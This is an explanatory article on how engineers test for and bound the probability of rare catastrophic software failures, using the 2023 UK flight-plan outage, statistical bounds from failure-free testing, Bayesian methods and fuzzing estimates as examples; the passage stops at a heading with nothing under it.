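# Testing for rare catastrophic failures in complex software systems

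## What a rare catastrophic failure in software is

Some software works correctly almost all the time but very occasionally fails with consequences that nobody would accept even once. Testing for such failures is a branch of reliability engineering. In ordinary testing, engineers run the program many times and repair what breaks. This works for faults that show up often, but it will usually miss a failure that happens once in ten million uses. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and computing have therefore developed other ways to look for rare failures and to judge how likely they are. Since 2024, researchers have adapted some of these methods to language models, the programs behind chatbots.

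### The flight plan of 28 August 2023

The company NATS controls most en-route air traffic over the United Kingdom. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest flying days of the year, it lost the ability to process flight plans automatically. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel of four outside members wrote for the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority.

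An airline that wants to cross controlled airspace files a flight plan that lists the waypoints (named points on the map) and airways along its route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds further waypoints and forwards the plan to the countries concerned. In the UK, a program called FPRSA-R picks out the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it on for display to controllers.

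At 08:32 FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, a waypoint named APSOV. To find the exit, it took the waypoints around the far boundary from Eurocontrol's enlarged list and searched the airline's filed plan for each in turn. The first two, SITET and ETRAT, were missing because Eurocontrol had added them. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in Normandy. The airline's plan contained a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, near the start of the route and, as NATS (2023) noted in a preliminary report a week later, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville.

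The program now had a route on which the aircraft left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical exception, an error the code could not handle, and disconnected itself so that no false data could reach controllers. A backup with its own power supply, data feed and equipment room took over at once, but it ran the same software, received the same plan and stopped in the same way. All of this took less than 20 seconds.

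Restarting did not help because a plan left the queue only when processing finished. This one never finished, so each new connection delivered it again. Staff entered flight data by hand at about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period, and NATS had to restrict flights. More than four hours passed before engineers at the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, worked out how to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

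The regulator estimated that the disruption affected over 700,000 people, about 300,000 of them through cancelled flights. The panel put the airlines' costs at about £65 million and the total cost at probably £75 million to £100 million. In the final report of its own investigation, NATS found no flight safety event that day and counted more than 15 million flight plans that the system had processed since September 2018 without such a stoppage. The failure required at least six conditions to coincide in one flight plan, and the system would have processed that plan if any one of them had been absent.

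### Fault, failure and severity

A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that appears when an input or state triggers the fault. Here the failure was the shutdown, and the fault was a missing rule. The code should have ignored any matching waypoint that came before the entry into UK airspace. NATS had described this rule in a design document, but the manufacturer left it out by mistake during coding.

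The history of the fault took time to establish, even in a case as well documented as this one. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the 2018 version of the system in a simulator and gave it the flight plan that had caused the failure. That version also lacked the rule, but it kept running because a separate check detected the nonsensical result and sent the plan for manual handling. The manufacturer had removed the check in a major rewrite in 2021. The rule had therefore been missing for five years when the system failed, but the plan could have shut the system down for at most about two and a half of them.

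Whether the shutdown was a failure depends on which requirement applies. NATS points out that the program acted as designed, and if the requirement is to keep false data away from controllers, the program met it. But airlines needed their flight plans processed, and by that standard it failed badly. A tester has to decide which requirement to use before counting failures.

Severity, the amount of harm a failure does, depends on the same choice. NATS grades technical events by their safety risk and by the minutes of delay they cause. Its provisional figure for the August failure was about 65,000 minutes, roughly five times the 12,395 minutes from a network failure that June. Delay minutes leave out cancelled flights, of which there were probably more than 1,500 that day, so the Civil Aviation Authority's panel judged that the measure significantly understates the effect on passengers. The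 choice of scale also affected auditing before the failure. The regulator had not audited the upgrades to FPRSA-R, largely because it saw no significant change of function and expected a malfunction to pose little danger to aircraft. It was right about that danger, but the harm came from lost airspace capacity, which its grounds for choosing what to audit gave little weight.

### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

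FPRSA-R stopped every time it was given the same plan, as the engineers who kept restarting it discovered. Its failure still has a probability, because nobody knows when the next triggering input will arrive. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, distinguishes the mechanism that turns a fault into a failure, which is usually deterministic, from the process by which failures occur in use, which is not.

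The idea fits in one formula. Let q(x) be the probability that the next use of the system presents the input x, and let f(x) be 1 if x triggers a failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the sum over all possible inputs:

p = Σ q(x) · f(x)

The program determines f, while the distribution q, called the operational profile, gives the probabilities of the inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. Testers know neither f nor q completely. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) describes this uncertainty as not knowing which inputs would cause failure or which inputs will occur. Some failures also depend on what other programs on the same machine are doing, in which case the input x must include that state.

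A program's probability of failure therefore depends on the setting in which it runs. An air traffic centre that never received a flight plan with two waypoints of the same name could run the 2021 software for ever without it failing in this way. The setting also changes over time. The Los Angeles flight had operated before on nominally the same route, but its exact track varied from day to day, and none had met all the necessary conditions until 28 August.

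The unit for the probability of failure, p, depends on the application. For a system that acts only when called on, engineers state p per demand. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, for example, had a target of one failure in a thousand demands. For flight-control software, which runs continuously, the usual target is 10^-9 failures per flight hour. For a language model, the natural unit is the query.

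The obvious estimate of FPRSA-R's failure rate is one in 15 million plans, or about 7 × 10^-8 per plan. A single event supports only a very rough estimate, and the denominator is also questionable. In 2023 NATS reasoned that no earlier plan could have had the characteristics that caused the failure, because the primary and backup systems had never before failed together. That inference doesn't hold for the years before the 2021 rewrite, because a 2024 simulator test showed that the 2018 version would have set such a plan aside and carried on. NATS still maintains that no such plan occurred in those years and that 15 million is the right figure. If so, the figure measures how rare the trigger is in UK traffic, but it overstates the track record of the program that failed, which had handled only the plans that came after the rewrite.

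### Why scale matters

A small p means little until one knows how often people use the system. Suppose that n uses are independent and each fails with probability p. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million and the system is used a million times a day, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over a day and more than 99.9% over a week. When p is small, the chance of at least one failure in n independent uses is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends on np, the expected number of failures. Reducing p a thousandfold, to 10^-9, would lower the daily chance to 0.1%, but the chance over a year of the same traffic would still be about 31%.

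Rare faults matter in ordinary software when many machines run it. In 1984 Adams used problem reports from large IBM systems to sort the faults in nine products by how often each would appear, and Littlewood reproduces his figures. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, each appearing about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault is negligible on one machine, but across 5,000 machines in similar use it appears about once a year. If the product contains a hundred such faults, some customer in that group encounters one about twice a week.

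The formula assumes that failures are independent. If they come in clusters, as when the same bad input arrives repeatedly, then for the same p there will be more days without failures and some days with many. Independence matters even more for backups. If the two copies of FPRSA-R had failed independently, each with probability 7 × 10^-8 per plan, the probability of both failing on the same plan would have been about 4 × 10^-15. Since they ran identical code, it was p. The backup protected against broken hardware, which NATS and the manufacturer told the panel was its main purpose, but not against a fault in the program. Separately written versions would have helped somewhat, but experiments that Littlewood cites found that such versions do not fail independently either.

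### Naive sampling and its cost

The most direct way to measure p is to draw N inputs at random from the operational profile, run the system on each, count the failures and divide by N. This is naive sampling, which statisticians call crude or plain Monte Carlo. On average it gives the right answer. The trouble is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Each run fails with probability p, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing by p gives the relative error:

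√((1 − p)/(pN))

For small p, this is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. The accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on that number. An error of 10% takes a hundred expected failures, and an error of 1% takes ten thousand. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) rearranges the formula to show that a relative error δ requires N = 1/(pδ²) runs. For p = 10^-5 and an error of 10%, that is ten million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same result as a rule of thumb, that estimating a probability near 10^-r takes about 10^(r+2) samples.

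Ten million runs at one second each take 116 days on a single machine, which is tedious but possible. Reaching the same accuracy for the flight-plan failure would take about 1.5 billion plans, or 500 years of traffic at the roughly 3 million plans the UK system processed each year. Faster computers alone would not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to produce that many realistic plans.

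With too few runs, the method gives misleading results. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) includes an example from structural engineering with a true failure probability of about 1.5 × 10^-5. Thirty separate simulations drew 4,000 samples each, and about 96.7% of them (29 of the 30) recorded no failure and so returned an estimate of exactly zero. The average count implies that the remaining simulation saw one failure, which made its estimate 1 in 4,000, about 17 times too high. That is the smallest nonzero estimate possible with 4,000 samples, so no simulation could have come close to the true probability. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (2021) calls the estimator useless when N is far below 1/p. The error formula gives no warning if the estimate of zero is substituted for the unknown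 p, because the standard deviation is then also zero, which looks like perfect certainty.

### Finding, estimating and bounding

Naive sampling tries to do several jobs at once, and better methods usually specialise. One of these jobs is finding a failure, which takes only one triggering input, even one that real users would hardly ever produce. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that nobody could reasonably have identified the fatal circumstances before the system went into service. That is convincing for random testing. The system handled over 400,000 flight plans in the acceptance tests for the 2021 version, and if the trigger occurs once in 15 million, that many random plans would have had less than a 3% chance of including it. The claim is less convincing for a deliberate search, because more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share an abbreviation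 with another, the industry knew this well, and NATS's own design document covered the case. The panel expected the manufacturer to turn that requirement into code and test it. However, the test plans did include other arrangements of duplicate waypoints, so the testers missed the failure despite looking in roughly the right place.

Estimating the probability of a known failure is a different task, and it requires the operational profile. Once an engineer has the Los Angeles plan, f in the formula for p is known for that input. The engineer must still estimate q, which is how often airlines will file plans that combine the same conditions. A search that finds a hundred triggering plans in an afternoon does not determine q, because it may have favoured plans that almost never occur.

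The hardest task is bounding the probability of failures nobody has seen. NATS has installed the missing rule, so the Devil's Lake plan can no longer stop the system. Some other plan might still raise an unforeseen exception, which is why the panel wanted a repair general enough to cope with other kinds of errors, "regardless of whether they have been previously envisaged or not". There are no examples of such a failure to study and no past occurrences from which to calculate a rate. The main direct evidence is a record of use without failure. Because a fix can introduce a new fault, Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last change. That evidence supports much weaker claims than safety engineers would like.

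## What failure-free testing can and cannot show

A record of use without failure puts an upper limit on p, the program's probability of failure. The limit is the largest value of p that would still give the program a reasonable chance of producing that record.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a program passes n tests that its testers drew independently from the operational profile. A program with failure probability p passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, and it has dropped to 5% when

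(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a program passes n tests without failing, the upper bound on its probability of failure per test, p, is 3/n at 95% confidence. If p were higher, the program would have had a better than 95% chance of failing at least once. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n. For software that runs continuously, hours replace tests. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the general rule that supporting a claim of fewer than 10^-x failures per hour takes 3 × 10^x failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10^x at 99%.

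The 95% confidence level is the chance that the tests would have exposed a program worse than the bound. This differs from the chance that this particular program is better than the bound, which also depends on how plausible that was before testing.

The UK flight-plan system had processed about 15 million plans before it stopped, a record that limits p to at most 2 × 10^-7 per plan. At 3 million plans a year, a p that high would still mean a stoppage every 20 months on average.

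Demonstrating the aviation target of 10^-9 failures per flight hour requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, puts the flying time of all the world's civil jets at about 50 million hours a year. If they all ran the same unchanged software, the demonstration would take 60 years. The target is strict but not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose software just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems.

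### Waiting for a failure

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through the alternatives in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They began with life testing, in which engineers run several copies of a system and wait for failures. If the mean time to failure is μ hours and n copies run side by side, the first failure takes μ/n hours on average. Their target was a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour and corresponds to a μ of 10^10 hours.

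| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^10 hours (1,141,550 years) |
| 10 | 10^9 hours (114,155 years) |
| 100 | 10^8 hours (11,415 years) |
| 10,000 | 10^6 hours (114 years) |

Butler and Finelli observed that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten copies. Stopping at the first failure also gives a very crude estimate, so a good estimate would take even longer.

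There is one exception. If a system receives K inputs per hour in use, and a tester can run each input in R hours, the expected test time for a mission of t hours with an allowed failure probability P is

R · K · t / P

A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second, each taking a tenth of a second to test, needs 1.14 million years of testing. A program that receives one input an hour, tested at the same speed, needs 31.7 years. With one input a month, 16 days would be enough. So testers can measure extreme reliability in a system that receives few inputs if they can run it much faster than it runs in real use. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would often help. Designers of real-time systems tend to use all the computing power they have, so a system with few inputs usually takes longer to process each one. Testers must also check every answer, which may take longer than producing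 it.

### Extrapolating from repairs

Developers see failures early in testing, when the program still has many faults. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the way failures become rarer as developers repair those faults, then extends the curve to predict the reliability of the current version. If the curve stayed accurate at very low failure rates, developers would not have to wait for the last rare failures to occur.

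Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. The failure probability per input of one program, A1, fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the six recorded stages of repair. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each repair cuts the failure probability by a factor of about four. The ten-hour mission involves 360,000 inputs, so the target of 10^-9 becomes 2.78 × 10^-15 per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs.

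Developers can repair a fault only after it has caused a failure. On the fitted line, fault number 23 appears once in about 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per input. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years for their last fault. Slow systems would need less time, but even with one input a minute and tests a thousand times faster than real use, A1 would need 42 years. All of these figures rest on the generous assumption that a line through six points stays straight when extended across eleven orders of magnitude.

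Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern of diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, but testing had taken 6,380 units, or 22 times as long. After 130 failures, the estimated mean had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 74,364, or 70 times as long. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair reduces the failure rate by less and requires more testing. The rarest of Adams's IBM faults, which each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running, are an extreme case.

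Growth models also tend to assume that repairs work, but a bad repair can make the program worse by any amount. Littlewood's rule is to count only operation since the last change, so under it every repair resets n in the 3/n bound to zero.

### Separately written versions

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining components that fail independently. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take the majority output. With three versions, the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input. If each version fails with probability 10^-6 per input, and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability of about 3 × 10^-12 per input. For a program that runs once a second, this is about 10^-8 per hour, and testing only has to verify the much higher failure rate of each version, which is feasible.

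Butler and Finelli object that the low figure comes entirely from assuming independence. Without that assumption, the same three versions could have a joint failure probability anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 per hour. Testing the assumption is as hard as testing the whole system. If each version fails once in 10^5 hours and two of them fail together once in 10^7 hours, joint failures are about a thousand times as frequent as independence would predict. A hundred years of testing would still probably show none, and the engineers would conclude that the versions were independent.

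Experimenters can test whether less reliable programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. Joint failures were so much more common than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. This result does not show whether very reliable programs fail independently, because their joint failures are too rare to count, but it does mean that independence should not be assumed without evidence.

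Teams that never communicate may still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 1% of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then has a failure probability of 10^-4, and two versions fail together on one input in a million, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason for joint failures; another is that separate teams make similar mistakes. Extra versions still help, but Bishop reads the experiments as supporting at most a hundredfold improvement, far less than the factor of more than 300,000 in the voting example.

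### Even odds

Testers usually know something about a program before they test it. Bayesian statistics represents that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer who knows nothing and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the program survives another t hours is

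t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running another year without failing, and only a 10% chance of running nine more. To expect a median of 10^9 further hours before failure, an observer must first see 10^9 hours without one.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that such an observer is unrealistic, so they also worked out how much prior belief could make up for a short test. In one of their examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand. To meet the requirement after the test, the observer must start with a 45.8% probability that the program would survive a million hours. The test adds only 4.2 percentage points to reach the required 50%.

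Such a strong prior is hard to justify. A development method's good record gives only limited support. If an observer starts with no opinion of a method and it then succeeds in all n projects, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but a proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Designers also cannot build in a safety margin, as they would for a bridge, because software behaves discontinuously.

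Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They held that their basic message was still valid and that some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand, while a newer reactor design proposed for the UK called for 10^-9. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the weak point was now the test equipment and the program that judges whether each answer is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that the 1993 paper had shown only how much evidence each claim needs. Many readers had taken it to set a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 on what anyone could demonstrate. Their own main change to the paper would be to pay more attention to how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

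### Taking the least favourable prior

The licensing of Sizewell B in the early 1990s showed why confidence in a failure rate must be calculated separately from the rate itself. The original requirement for the plant's software protection system was 10^-4 failures per demand, and the experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 10^-3 would be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted that figure, and later testing under realistic conditions supported it. During the discussions, some people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 10^-4, they could safely treat 10^-3 as certain.

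*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines when such reasoning is sound. Its method is now known as conservative Bayesian inference. Experts find it very hard to state a complete prior, so the assessor states only one or two beliefs that experts can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the worst answer, so gaps in the stated beliefs cannot make the program look better than it is.

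Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that p is no higher than y, and says nothing more about p. In the worst case, p equals y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next demand is x + y − xy. For 10^-3 to be a conservative estimate before any testing, an expert whose bound is 10^-4 must be 99.91% confident in that bound. Being "fairly" confident is therefore far from enough for the Sizewell argument.

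Testing helps quickly, because a program that fails on every demand cannot pass even one test. For an expert who is 99% sure that p is below 0.0005, the worst-case failure probability starts at 0.0105 and falls to 0.00057 after only 50 failure-free demands. Further testing canntake it below 0.0005, because the least favourable prior always puts all of that 99% at exactly 0.0005. The expert can get below this floor by giving some probability to the program having no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier to judge than the chance of an extremely small p, since a simple design and a formal proof are reasons to believe that the developers got everything right.

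Consider an assessor who is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and who has no view on how bad it is otherwise. The other 10% goes to a faulty program with some failure probability z. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the probability that the next one fails is

0.1 · z · (1 − z)^1000 / (0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − z)^1000)

| Failure probability if faulty (z) | Chance of passing 1,000 tests if faulty | Chance that it is faulty, after the tests | Chance that the next test fails |
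|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 0.00004 | 0.0005% | 4.8 × 10^-8 |
| 1.04 × 10^-3 | 0.35 | 3.8% | 3.9 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-4 | 0.90 | 9.1% | 9.1 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-5 | 0.99 | 9.9% | 9.9 × 10^-7 |

A program with a high failure rate would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one with a very low rate is unlikely to fail on the next test. The worst case lies between them, at a failure rate of about one in a thousand, which is just low enough for the program to have a fair chance of passing a thousand tests. Under this worst-case assumption, the estimated chance of failure on the next test is 3.9 × 10^-5. An observer who started out treating every failure rate as equally likely would put it at about 10^-3, some 25 times higher.

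This improvement comes from the 90% prior. With a 50% prior, the worst case is 2.8 × 10^-4, about seven times higher. Even with the 90% prior, the worst case falls only in proportion to 1/n, so reducing it to 10^-9 per test would take about 39 million failure-free tests. That is far fewer than 3 billion, and possible for some software that acts on demand, but it relies on a judgement of 90% that no test has checked.

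The worst-case prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so Bishop and colleagues warned against taking the worst-case figure for the next demand and multiplying it up to cover a lifetime of demands. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the lifetime problem directly. The assessor divides the possible values of p into intervals and states a probability for each. The method then gives the lowest possible chance of surviving the next m demands, given the successes and failures so far. When there have been no failures, the least favourable prior places each interval's probability at the point in that interval closest to a single critical value of p.

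To apply the solution to the 90% example, we shrink the lowest interval to the point p = 0, which represents having no faults. The chance of surviving another 1,000 demands is then at least 97.4%, and the least favourable z is 7.2 × 10^-4 instead of 1.04 × 10^-3. Compounding the single-demand figure over 1,000 demands would give 96.1%, which is safe but lower than necessary. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would give 50%. However many demands follow, the worst case for this assessor never falls below 90%, because a program without faults never fails.

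### When the tests are not independent

These results all assume that the tests are independent. In practice, one failure may make the next more likely, for instance because it corrupts the program's internal state or because difficult conditions persist. Successes can also cluster if the tests are all easy or the program that checks the answers misses mistakes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor is unsure whether the tests are independent.

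Besides p, their model has one other parameter, λ, which is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if λ equals p. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a program with a failure probability slightly above 10^-4 has the same 99.99% chance of passing a million tests as of passing one.

Salako and Zhao considered three hypothetical assessors who were between 60% and 83% sure that p was below 10^-4. Each gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between the tests and 5% to negative correlation. Under the usual assumption of independence, their confidence rises towards certainty as failure-free tests accumulate. In the conservative calculation, it at first rises with the usual figure, then peaks and falls towards zero. The 5% probability of positive correlation causes the entire fall, and the possibility of negative correlation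 makes no noticeable difference.

The reasoning is sound, though the result looks paradoxical. If tests are independent, any program with p above zero must fail eventually, so a run of passes becomes harder to explain as it grows. The run is easy to explain if the program is bad but every test just repeats the first result. An assessor who initially gives that possibility some probability, and gives none to p being exactly zero, will end up believing it. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the two calculations agree much better once the assessor drops the second condition and gives some probability to the program having no faults. The result is therefore more a reason to ask, after a long run of passes, whether the tests could have failed at all than an argument against long tests.

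Salako and Zhao's longer companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also allows for failures during testing. They find that a perfect record sometimes supports less confidence than a record with a few failures. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence that the outcomes vary and that the checker works. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not begin testing, because even favourable results will eventually reduce that confidence.

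### Whether to claim such numbers at all

Butler and Finelli considered two alternatives, relaxing the reliability requirement until it can be tested or giup on measuring reliability by experiment, and disliked both. British nuclear guidance took the first approach. Littlewood and Strigini report that it did not allow any safety case to assume that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which forced designers to add separate protection. Civil aviation took the second approach. The standard for airliner software stated that no available method gave trustworthy failure probabilities, so it set no probability requirement for software and prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to demanding an extremely low failure rate and then accepting evidence that cannot establish it.

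By 2011, some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respected rejected probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Others quoted the pair's own results in defence of the aviation standard, arguing that nobody can be asked for an impossible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that it leads to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about probability. If the calculation then shows little ground for confidence before a system enters service, they regard that as "a benefit, not a defect". Anyone who compares methods will find this reply hard to escape, though it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

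Bishop pointed out that if each critical system on an aircraft failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, which is roughly the rate testing can demonstrate, then 100 such systems per aircraft would cause about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. Airliners actually had about 40 accidents a year from all causes. Therefore, either software in service is far better than testing can prove, or its failures usually do no harm. He proposed basing a safety argument on what happens after a failure.

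Two things can keep a software failure from leading to repeated accidents. Pilots or backup systems may cope with it, so that it causes an accident only with probability a. Engineers may also find and repair the fault, which they manage after any given failure with probability r. A fault then causes 1/r failures on average before it disappears. If the software contains N dangerous faults, the expected number of accidents over the whole life of the fleet is at most

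N · a / r

This formula does not include the failure rate, provided that the fleet stays on the ground until each attempted repair is complete. Bishop's example has one dangerous fault, a one in ten chance of repair after each failure and a one in a thousand chance that a failure causes an accident. The expected totals are then at most ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, the accident bound roughly doubles to 0.021. Averaged over five years of growing use, this is 1.3 × 10^-9 accidents per hour, which is close to the aviation target, even though testers had shown only that the software fails less than once in 10,000 hours.

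The argument is valuable because it replaces one number that nobody can measure with several that engineers can influence. A better flight recorder, for instance, raises r. But N is no easier to establish than p was, and the model assumes that repairs add no new faults. The argument also depends on a being small. If the first failure is itself the catastrophe, a is 1, and the same example predicts ten catastrophes. Even when the average risk is low, the first passengers face a higher risk because they fly before the repairs. Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept such arguments. He suggested using this one to support a claim that the critical code has no faults, in case that claim is wrong.

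### Careless use of operating history

Manufacturers often want to count the hours a product has already run instead of doing special tests. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance because assessors kept encountering this argument. In their typical case, a company wants to use an existing operating system in safety equipment and has logs of about 10^8 failure-free hours. By the arithmetic behind the 3/n bound, that is more than enough to claim 10^-7 failures per hour at 99% confidence.

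Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the arithmetic usually doesn't apply. An operating system retains information as it runs, so the only independent trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, including the order and timing of every input. Such runs almost never repeat. Even restarting may not clear all the retained information, since the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared to help generate random numbers. The arithmetic also requires logs that captured every failure, including those hidden by other failures.

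Above all, future use must present inputs with the same probabilities as past use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the probabilities be "identical", though most engineers would accept "similar". Some industrial software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode, and the operating records will not include such periods. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, although its inputs differ from the old ones only in that respect. In another case, developers assured assessors that their product did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the product soon stopped working properly.

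A literal requirement for identical inputs would rule out almost any operating history. Protection systems that start from the same state each time, respond to one event and reset come closest to meeting it. The 3/n bound is practical for those systems, as the later testing at Sizewell B showed. Littlewood and Strigini also cite industrial projects in which representative tests predicted modest levels of reliability and later use confirmed the predictions.

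The same arithmetic gained public attention when it was applied to driverless cars. In a 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to travel to show that they killed no more people per mile than human drivers do. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

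The distance seemed out of reach for a test programme, but commercial taxi services have since covered much of it. Waymo, an American operator, announced in July 2025 that its cars had passed 100 million miles without a human driver. Even if no one had died over that distance, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would have been three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. The company also changed its software and moved into new cities during those miles, so counting them all towards one claim assumes that each new version was at least as safe as the one before and that the new streets were no harder to drive than the old ones.

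## Estimating the failures that tests have not yet reached

The 3/n bound depends only on the number of tests, not on what the program did during them. Two programs that each pass ten million tests get the same bound, even if one kept repeating a few behaviours while the other was still doing something new every few minutes. Most testers would trust the second program less. Software researchers have borrowed a method from ecology that quantifies this intuition.

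### Fuzzing and the question it leaves

Fuzzing is automated testing with generated inputs. A fuzzer typically takes a few sample files, alters them at random and runs the software on each result, while another tool checks for crashes and memory errors. Because this takes little human effort, companies do it on a huge scale. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had used more than 25,000 machines and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

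Sooner or later the fuzzer stops finding faults, either because few remain or because it cannot easily reach them, and the engineer has to decide whether to continue. The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to that decision. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the image library libjpeg-turbo and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code. The last new path was 18 minutes old after 12 hours but only 31 seconds old after 24 hours, even though new paths had become about ten times rarer by then.

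### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing devised a better estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. Suppose each input produces one behaviour, such as one path through the code. After n inputs, pick one at random and ask whether any of the others produced the same behaviour. None did if the behaviour is a singleton, meaning that it occurred exactly once. With f₁ singletons, the chance of picking one is

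f₁ / n

The next input will come from the same source as the one picked, so f₁/n also estimates the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input does something new.

The algebra confirms the argument. If behaviour i has probability wᵢ per input, the expected number of singletons after n inputs is Σ n · wᵢ · (1 − wᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives Σ wᵢ · (1 − wᵢ)^(n−1), which is exactly the expected discovery probability after n − 1 inputs. For large n, the difference between n − 1 and n inputs is negligible. The derivation assumes nothing about how many behaviours exist or how common each one is.

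For example, if a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and 40 behaviours have occurred exactly once, the discovery probability is about 40/10,000,000, or 4 × 10^-6. The tester should expect to run another 250,000 inputs before seeing a new behaviour, which takes about four minutes at a thousand inputs a second. When the rare behaviours are numerous, the number seen exactly once varies between similar runs by roughly its square root, here about six, so the estimate is accurate to within about 16%. Böhme also cites a general guarantee that the mean squared error is below 1/n, but it is little help here because it allows a typical error of 3 × 10^-4, about 80 times the estimate.

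### From new behaviour to unseen failure

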